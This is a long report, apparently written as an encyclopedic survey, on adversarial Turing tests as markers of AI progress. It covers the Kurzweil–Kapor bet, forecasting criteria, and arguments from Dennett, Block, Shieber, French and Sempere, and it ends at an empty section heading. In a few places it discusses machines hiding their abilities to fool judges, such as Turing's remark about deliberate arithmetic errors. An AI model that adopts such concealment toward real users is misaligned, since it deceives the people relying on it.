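# Adversarial Turing tests as indicators of AI timelines

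## What an adversarial Turing test is

A Turing test checks whether a machine can pass as human in conversation with a judge. Usually the judge also questions at least one real person, called the human foil, for comparison. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the foils do their best to prove that they are human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think.

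The demanding versions have since gained a second use, in forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters need events that can be dated, and people would disagree about when machines had become as capable as humans. A machine's first pass looks easier to date, because under agreed rules the machine has either fooled the judges or it has not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a bet in 2002 about such a pass, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating its date since 2022. Some forecasters use the first pass as a stand-in for the arrival of human-level AI. How well it works as a stand-in depends a good deal on the rules, which differ more than the shared name suggests.

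### Turing's game and his forecast

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The questions can cover almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 plus 70,764, which the respondent answers after half a minute with 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since accuracy would give it away.

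Turing's game was already adversarial in one sense, because the human player is on the interrogator's side. The interrogator also knows that one of the two players is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives this condition some weight, because a program that fools people who have no reason to be suspicious has not passed the test. Turing left open most of the other decisions an organiser has to make. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, he did not specify how long a game should last or how many should be played.

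Turing did publish one set of numbers, which readers have often mistaken for the rules. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast for about the year 2000, not a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage and the length of questioning as adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed for one prediction. The organisers of a 2014 event nonetheless used the figure to announce that a chatbot had passed, a misreading that *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) singles out.

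If Turing set a standard for passing, it was the comparison with the original man-and-woman game. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, reads that game as part of the scoring. If men fooled the interrogator in four games out of ten, for example, a machine would have to do at least as well. One that succeeded in only three would fail, even though it had fulfilled Turing's famous prediction. Other commentators hold that a machine passes when it does better than chance at persuading the interrogator that it is the human.

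*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a later BBC radio discussion with two colleagues, describes a version of the test in which a jury replaces the single interrogator and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Temtsin and colleagues note that Turing did not want experts on machines on the jury. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, reports his view that "at least 100 years" would pass before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. His dates for an easy version and a hard one, around 2000 and no earlier than 2052, are therefore half a century apart, so a forecast of when a machine will pass the Turing test needs to specify the version.

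### Casual and adversarial judges

An invented exchange may help show what a determined judge adds. The judge asks a hidden participant about the weekend. The participant types that it rained, the dog refused to go out and a lasagne got burnt. A casual judge would sympathise, ask what breed the dog is, learn that it is a beagle, and spend the remaining minutes on films. That judge would have checked only that each reply was plausible.

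An adversarial judge who is told about the same burnt lasagne tests whether the story holds up. The judge asks who ate it, then twenty minutes later, in the middle of another subject, calls it a curry to see whether the participant objects. Next, the judge asks for an explanation of the Portuguese rules on inheritance tax. Most people would type "no idea, why?", but a machine that stops imitating a person might produce four accurate paragraphs in four seconds. Meanwhile, in the other window, the foil volunteers whatever she thinks a machine would get wrong, because she wants the machine to lose.

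The four paragraphs are a tell, meaning a feature of a machine's behaviour that helps a judge identify it. Losing track of the lasagne would also be a tell. In most jobs, losing track of things like that would be a nuisance, whereas a client might pay for the tax answer. A judge who wants to win will use either tell, so a machine can fail an adversarial test by being too capable as easily as by not being capable enough.

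Turing recognized that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a man's and so fail the test, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. That reply is good enough for someone who wants a sufficient condition for thinking. It is less helpful to a forecaster, because machines could think long before they can pass the test.

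### Two demanding versions

Kurzweil and Kapor made their wager through the Long Now Foundation, which administers bets on distant outcomes and gives the winnings to charity. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. They held opposite views of what human conversation demands of a machine but agreed on a procedure, which *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) describes in detail.

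Twenty years later, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote the definition used in the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). A test is long if the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every judge and every foil has an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges try in good faith, and to the best of their abilities, to unmask the machine, while the foils try equally hard to show that they are human. Turing, by contrast, wanted experts kept off the jury.

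| | Long Bet (2002) | Long, informed, adversarial test (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours for each judge with each participant | At least two consecutive hours of communication between the machine and the judges |
| Number of judges | Three | Not fixed |
| Expertise of judges | No requirement; a committee chooses them | Expert understanding of current AI and its failures |
| Human foils | Three, all strangers to the judges | Number not fixed; the same expertise as the judges |
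| Medium | Text, as in instant messaging | Any, provided that it allows natural language |
| Pass rule | The machine convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness equals or exceeds that of at least two foils | At least 50% of judges rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the foils |

In the Long Bet's test, each judge interviews the machine and the three foils for two hours each, so a single trial takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours of interviews in total. A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules do not include a method for combining their results. All four participants may invent their life stories. A three-person committee, whose main task is to prevent cheating, writes the detailed procedures. It has one member from each side of the bet and a third chosen by those two, or appointed by the foundation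 if they cannot agree.

A machine must satisfy both parts of the pass rule. In the first, each judge gives a separate verdict, human or machine, on every participant. In the second, each judge ranks the four participants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), presumably because a lenient judge could call all four human. A machine would pass with the following invented ranks.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
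|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The machine ties with Foil B and beats Foil C, so it has matched two foils. If two judges also gave it the verdict "human", it has passed, although no judge ranked it first and two placed it third out of four. However, the machine cannot win Kurzweil his bet if two of the three judges rank it as the least human. Its median rank would then be 1, and a foil could have a median that low only if two judges also ranked that foil last, when only one last place remains.

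An older contest, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1991 to 2019 and gave a bronze medal to the best program entered. It reserved a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that passed a harder test that went beyond text. Temtsin and colleagues report that no program ever won the silver or the gold.

### What a pass allows

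Barnett's pass rule is lenient. In a trial with five foils and one machine, 20 per cent of the foils is one, so a judge counts in the machine's favour if he or she finds it more human than at least one foil. Judges count against the machine only if they rank it last, which amounts to naming it as the impostor. The machine passes if no more than half of the judges rank it last.

A judge who guessed at random among six participants would name the machine about 17% of the time. Under the rule, the machine still passes if 50% of the judges name it, which is three times the rate of guessing. Even with a panel of ten, random guessing would lead five or more judges to name the machine in only about one trial out of 65. An observer who saw five correct answers out of ten would reasonably conclude that the judges could detect something, but Metaculus would record a pass.

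Under this rule, a machine could pass the long, informed, adversarial test even if a good many experts recognised it. With five foils, it fails only if more than half of the judges, all of them experts, correctly pick it out of the group of six.

How generous this is depends on the number of foils, which the definition leaves to the organisers. With a single foil, being "more human than at least 20% of the foils" means that half of the judges must find the machine more human than that one person, which is the rate expected if they cannot tell the two apart. With five foils, the machine can pass even if half of the judges rank it as the least human of the six, three times the rate expected by chance. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) adopted a stricter variant, in which half of the judges must find the machine more human than a third of the foils, or two foils out of five instead of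 one. Samotsvety also wanted a stronger opponent, a person from the top 5% with access to experts on various topics.

In addition to the pass rule, a forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide when and how it is settled. Barnett's Metaculus question resolves on the date when someone publishes a credible document showing that a machine has passed a well-designed test, so somebody has to organise the trial and find experts for it. Metaculus administrators may throw out trials with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. The Manifold prediction-market question *AGI When?* instead resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial test. If a capable machine appeared and nobody tested it, the Manifold question could resolve while the Metaculus question stayed open.

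### From a pass to a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Two common levels are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and transformative AI, whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. AGI is defined by what a system can do, so laboratory tests could in principle establish that it has arrived. Interviewing a machine could not establish that transformative AI has arrived, because that depends on changes in output, work and the pace of invention.

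Several definitions of AGI include a Turing test. A Metaculus question on "general AI", whose criteria the Longterm Wiki reproduces, requires a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text. Another, on "weakly general AI", has four criteria, including a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates this as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Samotsvety and Manifold use a Turing test as their only criterion for when AGI arrives.

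Defining AGI as whatever passes the test is convenient for settling bets, but it means that a pass indicates AGI only by definition. The definition gives no information about what happens to jobs or economic growth. Finding out whether the test indicates anything more requires comparing a pass with something the test does not define. Transformative effects are the natural candidate, since they are the main reason people outside the field care about timelines.

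In this report, "the gap" means the time from the first pass of an adversarial test to transformative effects. If a machine first passes in 2030 and the transformation comes in 2036, the gap is six years. The gap is negative if the transformation comes first. These dates are only illustrative, and a real transformation would be spread over years, whereas a pass happens on a particular day. Forecasters have tried to estimate a similar interval. Metaculus also lists a question on how many years will separate a pass at the Loebner silver level from AGI, though AGI is a capability rather than an effect on the world.

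It is unclear, even to people who use the test as their marker, whether a pass would come before transformative effects. Samotsvety defined AGI by an adversarial test but conceded in the same passage that judges might still be able to identify a system as an AI long after its economic value had become very high. In that case, transformative effects would come before a pass, and anyone waiting for a pass as a warning would wait too long.

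The other question is how well we could predict one date from the other, and knowing the order of events does not answer it. If transformative effects were certain to come first, with a pass following almost exactly three years later, the pass would be useless as an alarm, but we could turn a good forecast of its date into a good forecast of the transformation by subtracting three years. If the pass were instead certain to come first, by anywhere from one to forty years, the order would be right for an alarm, but even a perfect forecast of the pass would leave the date of the transformation almost as uncertain as before.

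## The case that passing would mark human-level general ability

Kurzweil and Kapor disagreed about whether a machine would pass by 2029, but both thought passing would require something close to a human mind. Under the rules of their bet, *A Wager on the Turing Test*, a computer has demonstrated human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably distinguish it from a human. If that is right, a forecast of the first pass is also a forecast of AGI, even if AGI is not defined as passing the test. The argument for this view has five steps.

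1. A judge may ask about almost any field of human life.
2. An expert judge will aim at the known weaknesses of machines.
3. Two hours give the judge time to follow up on suspicious answers.
4. The judge would therefore probably catch a machine that lacked some important human ability.
5. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the machine has human-level general ability.

According to this argument, passing the test is enough to show general ability, but a machine need not pass to have it. Turing's admission that a thinking machine might fail therefore does not count against the argument.

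### What two hours of questions can reveal

Turing chose typed conversation because, as he wrote in his 1950 paper, questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He left out appearance because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The idea that open conversation is hard for a machine is much older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes was confident that no machine could reply meaningfully to whatever people said to it.

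Turing also gave an example of follow-up questions, which he compared to an oral examination that can establish whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that opens with a comparison to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well. The witness replies that it would not scan. The interrogator says that a winter's day would scan, but the witness thinks that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then suggests that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds people of Christmas, and that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness doubts that the interrogator is serious, because the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. The four questions test the witness's grasp of metre and connotation, knowledge of a novel, and ability to tell when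 someone is teasing.

A rough calculation shows how much a longer test and an expert judge can improve the chance of exposing a machine's weakness. Suppose that a machine has one serious weakness, that the judge asks one question a minute, and that any question touching the weakness exposes it. If one question in 50 touches it by chance, a judge who asks at random will miss it in about 90 per cent of five-minute games, but in only 9 per cent of two-hour games. An expert might touch it with one question in ten, and would then miss it in 59 per cent of five-minute games, but in only about three two-hour games out of a million. The figures are invented, and real questions are not independent, but they suggest that a two-hour test would expose such a weakness far more reliably than a five-minute one.

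Experts can only test for weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. If a new kind of machine has different weaknesses, they may do little better than a judge who asks questions at random. The argument also covers only abilities that affect a conversation. A two-hour typed conversation would not establish whether a machine could repair a boiler or run a project for six months.

The move from step 4 to step 5 also depends on the pass rule. Under the lenient Metaculus rule, a machine can pass a trial with five foils even if half of the experts find the kind of weakness that step 4 describes. A pass against a single foil would be better evidence.

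### Dennett's quick probe

No judge can check every human ability, even in two hours, so the argument relies on sampling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?* (reprinted in 2004), arguing that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption. A conversation is a quick probe because it quickly gives information about a range of abilities that would take far too long to test one by one.

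Dennett compared the Turing test to a test for great cities. He proposed calling a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles for lunch. A city that can offer all of these on an ordinary day almost certainly has a great deal else, even though quenelles do not themselves make a city great. A visitor can also check the list much faster than the whole city.

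A small town could pass the test for a great city without being one. Its chamber of commerce might hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt, just to fit the list. The makers of a program could cheat on a Turing test in the same way if they knew the questions in advance or could limit the subjects. An unrestricted test is harder to cheat on, since the judge picks the questions on the day and can change them in response to the answers.

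Dennett had seen a probe work on CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the former US secretary of state. The program did well on questions about people Vance had met. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, which was just outside the program's usual range, it could answer neither yes nor no. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett also recalls chairing the committee of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, for three of its early years.

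### Kurzweil, Kapor and the value of a doubter

The two sides of the 2002 wager explained their reasoning in two essays, which the Long Now Foundation published with the terms as *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kurzweil held a strong form of step 4, that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than those behind human intelligence, would enable a machine to pass a properly designed test.

He expected a machine to pass by 2029 because he thought the necessary hardware and software would both exist by then. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected conventional chips to reach that figure before 2020. He expected researchers to develop the software by scanning and modelling the brain to copy its methods, and counted about two dozen of its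 several hundred regions as already done. He thought the brain's design had to be manageable because the useful information in the human genome takes up only 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He attributed most of the brain's complexity to its contact with the world, so he thought a machine would also need an education, but could get one quickly by reading all of human literature and millions of web sites.

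Kurzweil also thought that a machine at human level would "necessarily soar past it", because electronic circuits are millions of times faster than neurons and machines can instantly share what they learn. If he is right, transformative effects should follow soon after a pass. His date could turn out to be correct even though much of his reasoning for it did not. The language models of the 2020s did not come from brain scanning, although they do learn largely from text.

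Kapor doubted that reading would be enough. He thought that people learn mainly through experience, with books adding to that, and that much of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit and unwritten, so a machine could not find it in a library. People have bodies, perceive their surroundings, feel emotions that shape what they can think, and reflect on themselves. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He found it much harder to imagine one that could talk about being human with a smart judge determined to expose it. He also pointed to earlier disappointments, such as the boom and bust in expert systems in the 1980s.

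The cognitive scientist Robert French made a more precise version of this argument in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000). He argued that a computer could pass a rigorous test only if it had experienced the world as people do. He proposed asking "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations a person builds up over a lifetime. To invent an example, a judge might ask whether "Brindlewick" would be a better name for a cheese or a lorry. Most people would have an immediate opinion but could not explain where it came from. French argued that such questions could reveal even physical differences between the participants.

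Kapor's doubts are reasons to expect a late pass or none, but they also support the test as a demanding marker, because they are all claims about how much a machine would need to pass. If Kapor and French are right, a machine that passed would have acquired a great deal of tacit human knowledge as well as the contents of books. We would learn much less from a test that everyone expected a machine to pass next year. The two sides of the bet therefore gave complementary reasons to take a pass seriously, though they disagreed about the date.

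However, a pass would also be evidence against Kapor's premises. If a machine with no body and no childhood passed two hours of questioning by expert judges, it might have learnt tacit knowledge from text, or the judges might have failed to probe for it. Only the first explanation would support step 5. To tell which was right, somebody would have to read the transcripts and see what the judges asked.

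### Block's lookup machine

Philosophers have mostly argued about a slightly different inference, from good conversation to intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber sets it out as two premises in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007): anything that passes can produce sensible replies, and anything that can produce sensible replies is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had attacked the second premise in 1981 by describing a hypothetical machine that replies sensibly to everything but has no intelligence.

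In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that replies from a stored list of conversations. A large and clever team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies would always make sense, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought of all its jokes.

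The list would be enormous, as Block showed in an objection to his own argument. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's test would require about 100 of them. Each additional sentence would multiply the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵.

| Sentences so far | Time at 100 sentences an hour | Possible sequences |
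|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | just over a minute | 10³⁰ |
| 6 | under 4 minutes | 10⁹⁰ |
| 14 | over 8 minutes | 10²¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 hour | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| 200 | 2 hours | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so by the sixth sentence there are more sequences than atoms. Many of the sequences would not be sensible conversations, and Block described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's sentences then multiply the number of branches. If the judge said 50 sentences in an hour, this machine would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

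Block did not think this mattered, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. If an unintelligent machine with that capacity is even logically possible, intelligence must be something else, just as a definition of life is wrong if it would include paper clips.

### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but denies that this makes passing the test poor evidence. He borrows an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering a series of unpredictable questions, with a small, known chance of error.

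One such proof concerns two large networks of dots and lines. Someone claims that the networks are different, not the same one drawn in two ways. Checking this directly could take far too long, so the checker secretly picks one of the two, scrambles the drawing and asks which it was. The claimant can always work out the answer if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the checker has very good reason to believe the claim, without having proved it in the ordinary sense.

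Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. Suppose a machine has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If a judge samples k conversations at random, a machine without that capacity has a chance of less than e^(−k/16) of replying sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, which consecutive questions from one judge are not. Shieber points out that a judge who uses the results of earlier tests to design each new one could, in theory, do much better than random sampling.

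This rules out lucky machines, but not Block's, which would have the capacity. Shieber uses physics to argue against that machine. Each bit of information in a conversation, meaning each choice between two equally likely alternatives, doubles the number of conversations that a table has to cover. Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately generous figure that takes roughly 670 doublings to reach. Written English carries about one bit per character, so a table as large as the universe could cover only conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber's figure, the limit would be only about 800 words.

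Both parts of the argument are necessary. If its makers had guessed a judge's questions, a machine could easily store good replies to them. The sampling argument shows that the machine could also have answered questions nobody asked, and the physics shows that no table could hold all those answers. So a machine that keeps passing unrestricted tests of a minute or more must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, uses this result to counter the complaint that language models merely memorize. He also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that a machine elaborate enough to do well on any range of tests would "hardly be considered an adequate proof". Turing expected such a machine to be exposed by repeating the same mistake, and was more impressed by the prospect of one that could learn.

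Shieber compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, which convinces only the person who asks the questions, because only that person knows that they were unpredictable. Anyone who learns of a pass from a published report lacks that assurance, since a transcript of a rehearsed demonstration looks exactly like a transcript of a real test. Shieber also gives a six-line program that could pass two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so that each judge would be talking to a human. Organisers of a long adversarial test would therefore have to isolate the machine and keep the questions secret, and a forecaster would have to trust that they had done so.

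### What remains of Block's point

Block's argument still holds as a claim about the concept of intelligence. Whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produced it, so good behaviour cannot logically guarantee that a reply is intelligent. Shieber acknowledges this and adds that he has defeated only this one argument against the test. Someone could still find a better reason to deny that sensible conversation is enough for intelligence.

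Forecasters do not need to settle this dispute, because they mostly want to know what a machine can do. If Block's machine could exist and its programmers had written good answers to questions about tax and medicine, people would pay to use it, even if it were no more intelligent than a toaster. But it could not go beyond what its programmers had thought of, and that would matter a great deal for whether it could transform science. Since a machine of that kind cannot exist, a real pass would at least rule out that the machine lacked this ability because it only repeated its programmers' answers.

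Block's more practical suggestion was a hybrid of a modest number of stored conversations and tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that posed as a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and turning them into questions. The hybrid would not have to be perfect, because people in long tests also misread questions, get bored and complain. Shieber's argument from physics does not rule out such hybrids. Expert judges are a better defence against them, and Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

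### Whether a pass has already happened

In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The opening, reprinted by Conffab (2026), presents Turing's game as a test of flexible, general competence. It cites a March 2025 experiment in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, and evidence that readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts. The comment concludes that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist, as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous.

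The opposing view is that only an unrestricted adversarial test would count. Dennett called the unrestricted version "the only test that is of any theoretical interest at all". Douglas Hofstadter had earlier taken the same position in his dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, which centers on unrestricted questioning. On this view, a judge may ask anything that one could ask a person, including puzzles, since Turing's own interrogator sets a chess problem. The judges in the 2025 experiment were free to choose their topics, which satisfies step 1. But they were not experts and had only five minutes, so steps 2 and 3 lend the result little support. The result is much weaker evidence of general ability than passing a long adversarial test with informed judges would be.

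Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics for hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can already do. This criticism is fair when someone invents a harder test after each pass. It is less fair for adversarial Turing tests, because Dennett insisted on unrestricted questions in 1985, the Long Bet set a length of two hours in 2002, and Barnett asked for expert judges in 2022, all before GPT-4.5 existed. The criticism would be fair if a machine passed under those conditions and the same people then asked for a four-hour test.

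*Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement into an indisputable result. The 2025 pass is still disputed. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) finds that some people think language models have passed and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. A properly run long test could persuade some of those who deny it, but it would do less to persuade people who reject the comparison between AI and human intelligence. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), for example, argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and so does not belong mainly to the isolated individuals that a Turing test compares.

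## The case that AI transforms the economy while it can still be detected

A machine might have a great deal of ability without being able to pass an adversarial Turing test, even if passing would be strong evidence of general ability. Nuño Sempere, one of the Samotsvety forecasters, applies this point to the economy in a short blog post, *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (2023). He finds it plausible that people will keep finding ways to tell AI systems from humans, but thinks this will make little difference to the systems' economic value.

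Sempere's title refers to the Voight-Kampff test, which he spells without the "h", in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982). Ball notes in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless* that the film opens with an examiner using the test to distinguish a human from an android. The androids are almost indistinguishable from people except when they talk about certain emotions and memories. They do hard and dangerous work on other planets, where it hardly matters that an examiner on Earth could identify them.

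Sempere had recently been forecasting when AGI would arrive under the definition that Samotsvety published the same month, in which the human foil is unusually strong and can consult experts. The foil is in the "top 5%", meaning that they answer knowledge questions better than 95 per cent of the population. Access to experts makes the foil harder to match, but it also makes specialist knowledge less of a tell. A judge who receives a good answer about Portuguese inheritance tax can no longer assume that it came from the machine, unless it came suspiciously fast. Sempere worried that, because of other tells unrelated to knowledge, a system that met the definition might take "a really long time" to develop, even if AI was already having a large economic impact.

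Samotsvety partly accepted this. It told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", not literally, so that odd edge cases would not determine their answers. As a result, their dates are not strictly forecasts of when an AI will pass the test.

### Sempere's list of tells

Sempere suggested four tells for image generators and six for language models. Some would bother a paying user much more than others, and some have lasted better.

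| Possible tell in January 2023 | Does it spoil the work? | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or hidden messages in images | No | Stronger, since EU law now requires machine-readable marks |
| Images that are too pretty or too perfect | Sometimes | Weaker, but still familiar |
| Malformed hands, teeth and lettering | Often | Much weaker |
| Faults in lighting, consistency and the arrangement of objects | Often | Weaker |
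| Poor grasp of intimate fears, shame and sexual attraction | Rarely, outside fiction and counselling | Unclear |
| Ignorance of recent news | Often | Much weaker when the model can search the web |
| Bland speech | Sometimes | Weaker when the user asks for another style |
| Catchphrases and favourite expressions | Rarely | Still common, though the phrases change |
| Few original ideas | Yes, in research and the arts | Weaker, though people disagree about how much |
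| Trouble with some jokes and with pictures made of typed characters | Rarely | Weaker |

The clearest improvements are in tells that spoiled the product. Developers had a commercial reason to fix six-fingered hands and misspelt headlines, because customers won't pay for a poster with either, but few people stop using a model because it has a favourite phrase. If developers keep fixing the most commercially damaging faults first, the remaining tells will increasingly be ones that matter little to users. That would make Sempere's argument stronger than it was when he wrote it, because several of the faults on his list limited what people could do with AI in 2023.

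His own example was a profile picture. He combined a historical image with a picture of himself and used DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to change the jacket to include a white shirt. He liked the result enough to use it on his social media profiles, even though a careful viewer might find traces of its origin. He thought that trouble with teeth, or with how objects relate to each other, was equally weak evidence about whether image generators could replace many thousands of artists.

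Sempere's example favours his claim, because he only wanted a picture he liked. People value a condolence letter, a witness statement or a friendship partly because a person is behind it, and a sign that an AI was behind it instead could destroy that value. A company that wants its accounts reconciled has no such concern. Sempere's claim is therefore more convincing for routine paid work than for everything people do for one another, but such work is a large part of any economy.

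Sempere concluded that he cared about something closer to the real-world impact of these systems than to whether anyone could identify them. In a comment below Samotsvety's forecast, he warned against relying on GDP to measure that impact, because it misses much of the value of something like Wikipedia.

### Why some tells might last

The conclusion holds if expert judges can still tell AI from humans when AI transforms the economy, so the "always" in the title is stronger than necessary. Two older arguments give reasons to expect that judges could.

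One argument starts from Turing's admission that a machine could think and still lose his game. Typed conversation hides a machine's appearance but still reveals differences in speed, knowledge and style, many of which are as irrelevant as appearance to whether the machine can do a job.

The other argument is more ambitious. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) argued that a machine would need human experience to pass. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify anything they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses all fail. French thought that Turing's test had the same defect, because it could certify only the human kind of intelligence. In his later paper, he wrote that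 a machine would have to be a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves" to pass. The parable suits the economic argument because aircraft that would fail the seagull test have carried billions of passengers.

French also explained how a judge could expose the machine. Before the test, the judge asks a group of people from the same culture as the foil 50 to 100 unusual questions and averages their answers. One of French's questions asks people to rate dry leaves as hiding places on a scale from 0 to 10. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but many people would think of children burying themselves in a heap of them, and French suggested a rating of about 4. During the test, the judge asks both participants the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the averages. French expected the machine to lose, because no programmer could write down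 everything people learn from experiences like falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. He did not think banning such questions would help, since questions about jokes, poems and advertising slogans draw on the same associations.

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that people have already written much of this experience down without meaning to. He tested the idea on another of French's questions, which asks how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a glamorous actress, an accountant in a W.C. Fields film and a child's teddy bear. Turney used AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages, to find how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear" on relevant pages. He converted the frequencies into ratings from 1 to 10 using a rule he had fixed in advance. The actress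 got 1, the accountant 2 and the teddy bear 10, the order French had predicted.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The rule always gave the lowest frequency a 1 and the highest a 10, so only the order and the middle rating could have come out wrong. The actress's rating depended on a single page about a milk advertising campaign that contained the word "Fluid". Turney's only check on whether the answers seemed human was an informal survey, although French himself apparently agreed that they did. Still, a program that only counted which words occur together came surprisingly close to doing something that French thought required living a human life. Today's language models learn far subtler patterns from far more text, so they have probably picked up many more of these associations, though only experiments can show how closely theirs match people's.

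French's scoring method would also favour a machine that had learnt from many people's writing, because it rewards whichever participant is closer to the average, and individuals are seldom average. If a typical person's ratings differed from the group's averages by two points and the machine's differed by at most one, the judge would name the machine as the human. A more careful judge would notice that the machine's answers were too typical and identify it that way. But an advertising agency might pay well for those typical answers, because they would predict how the average person would react to a new name.

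Turney's reply therefore weakens French's claim that only something that has lived a human life could pass, but not the economic case. Turney also agreed with French that the test is too strong, because a truly alien intellect is bound to fail it. Whether judges can keep finding differences as models improve depends partly on statistics and partly on what developers choose to do.

### What developers gain by leaving tells in

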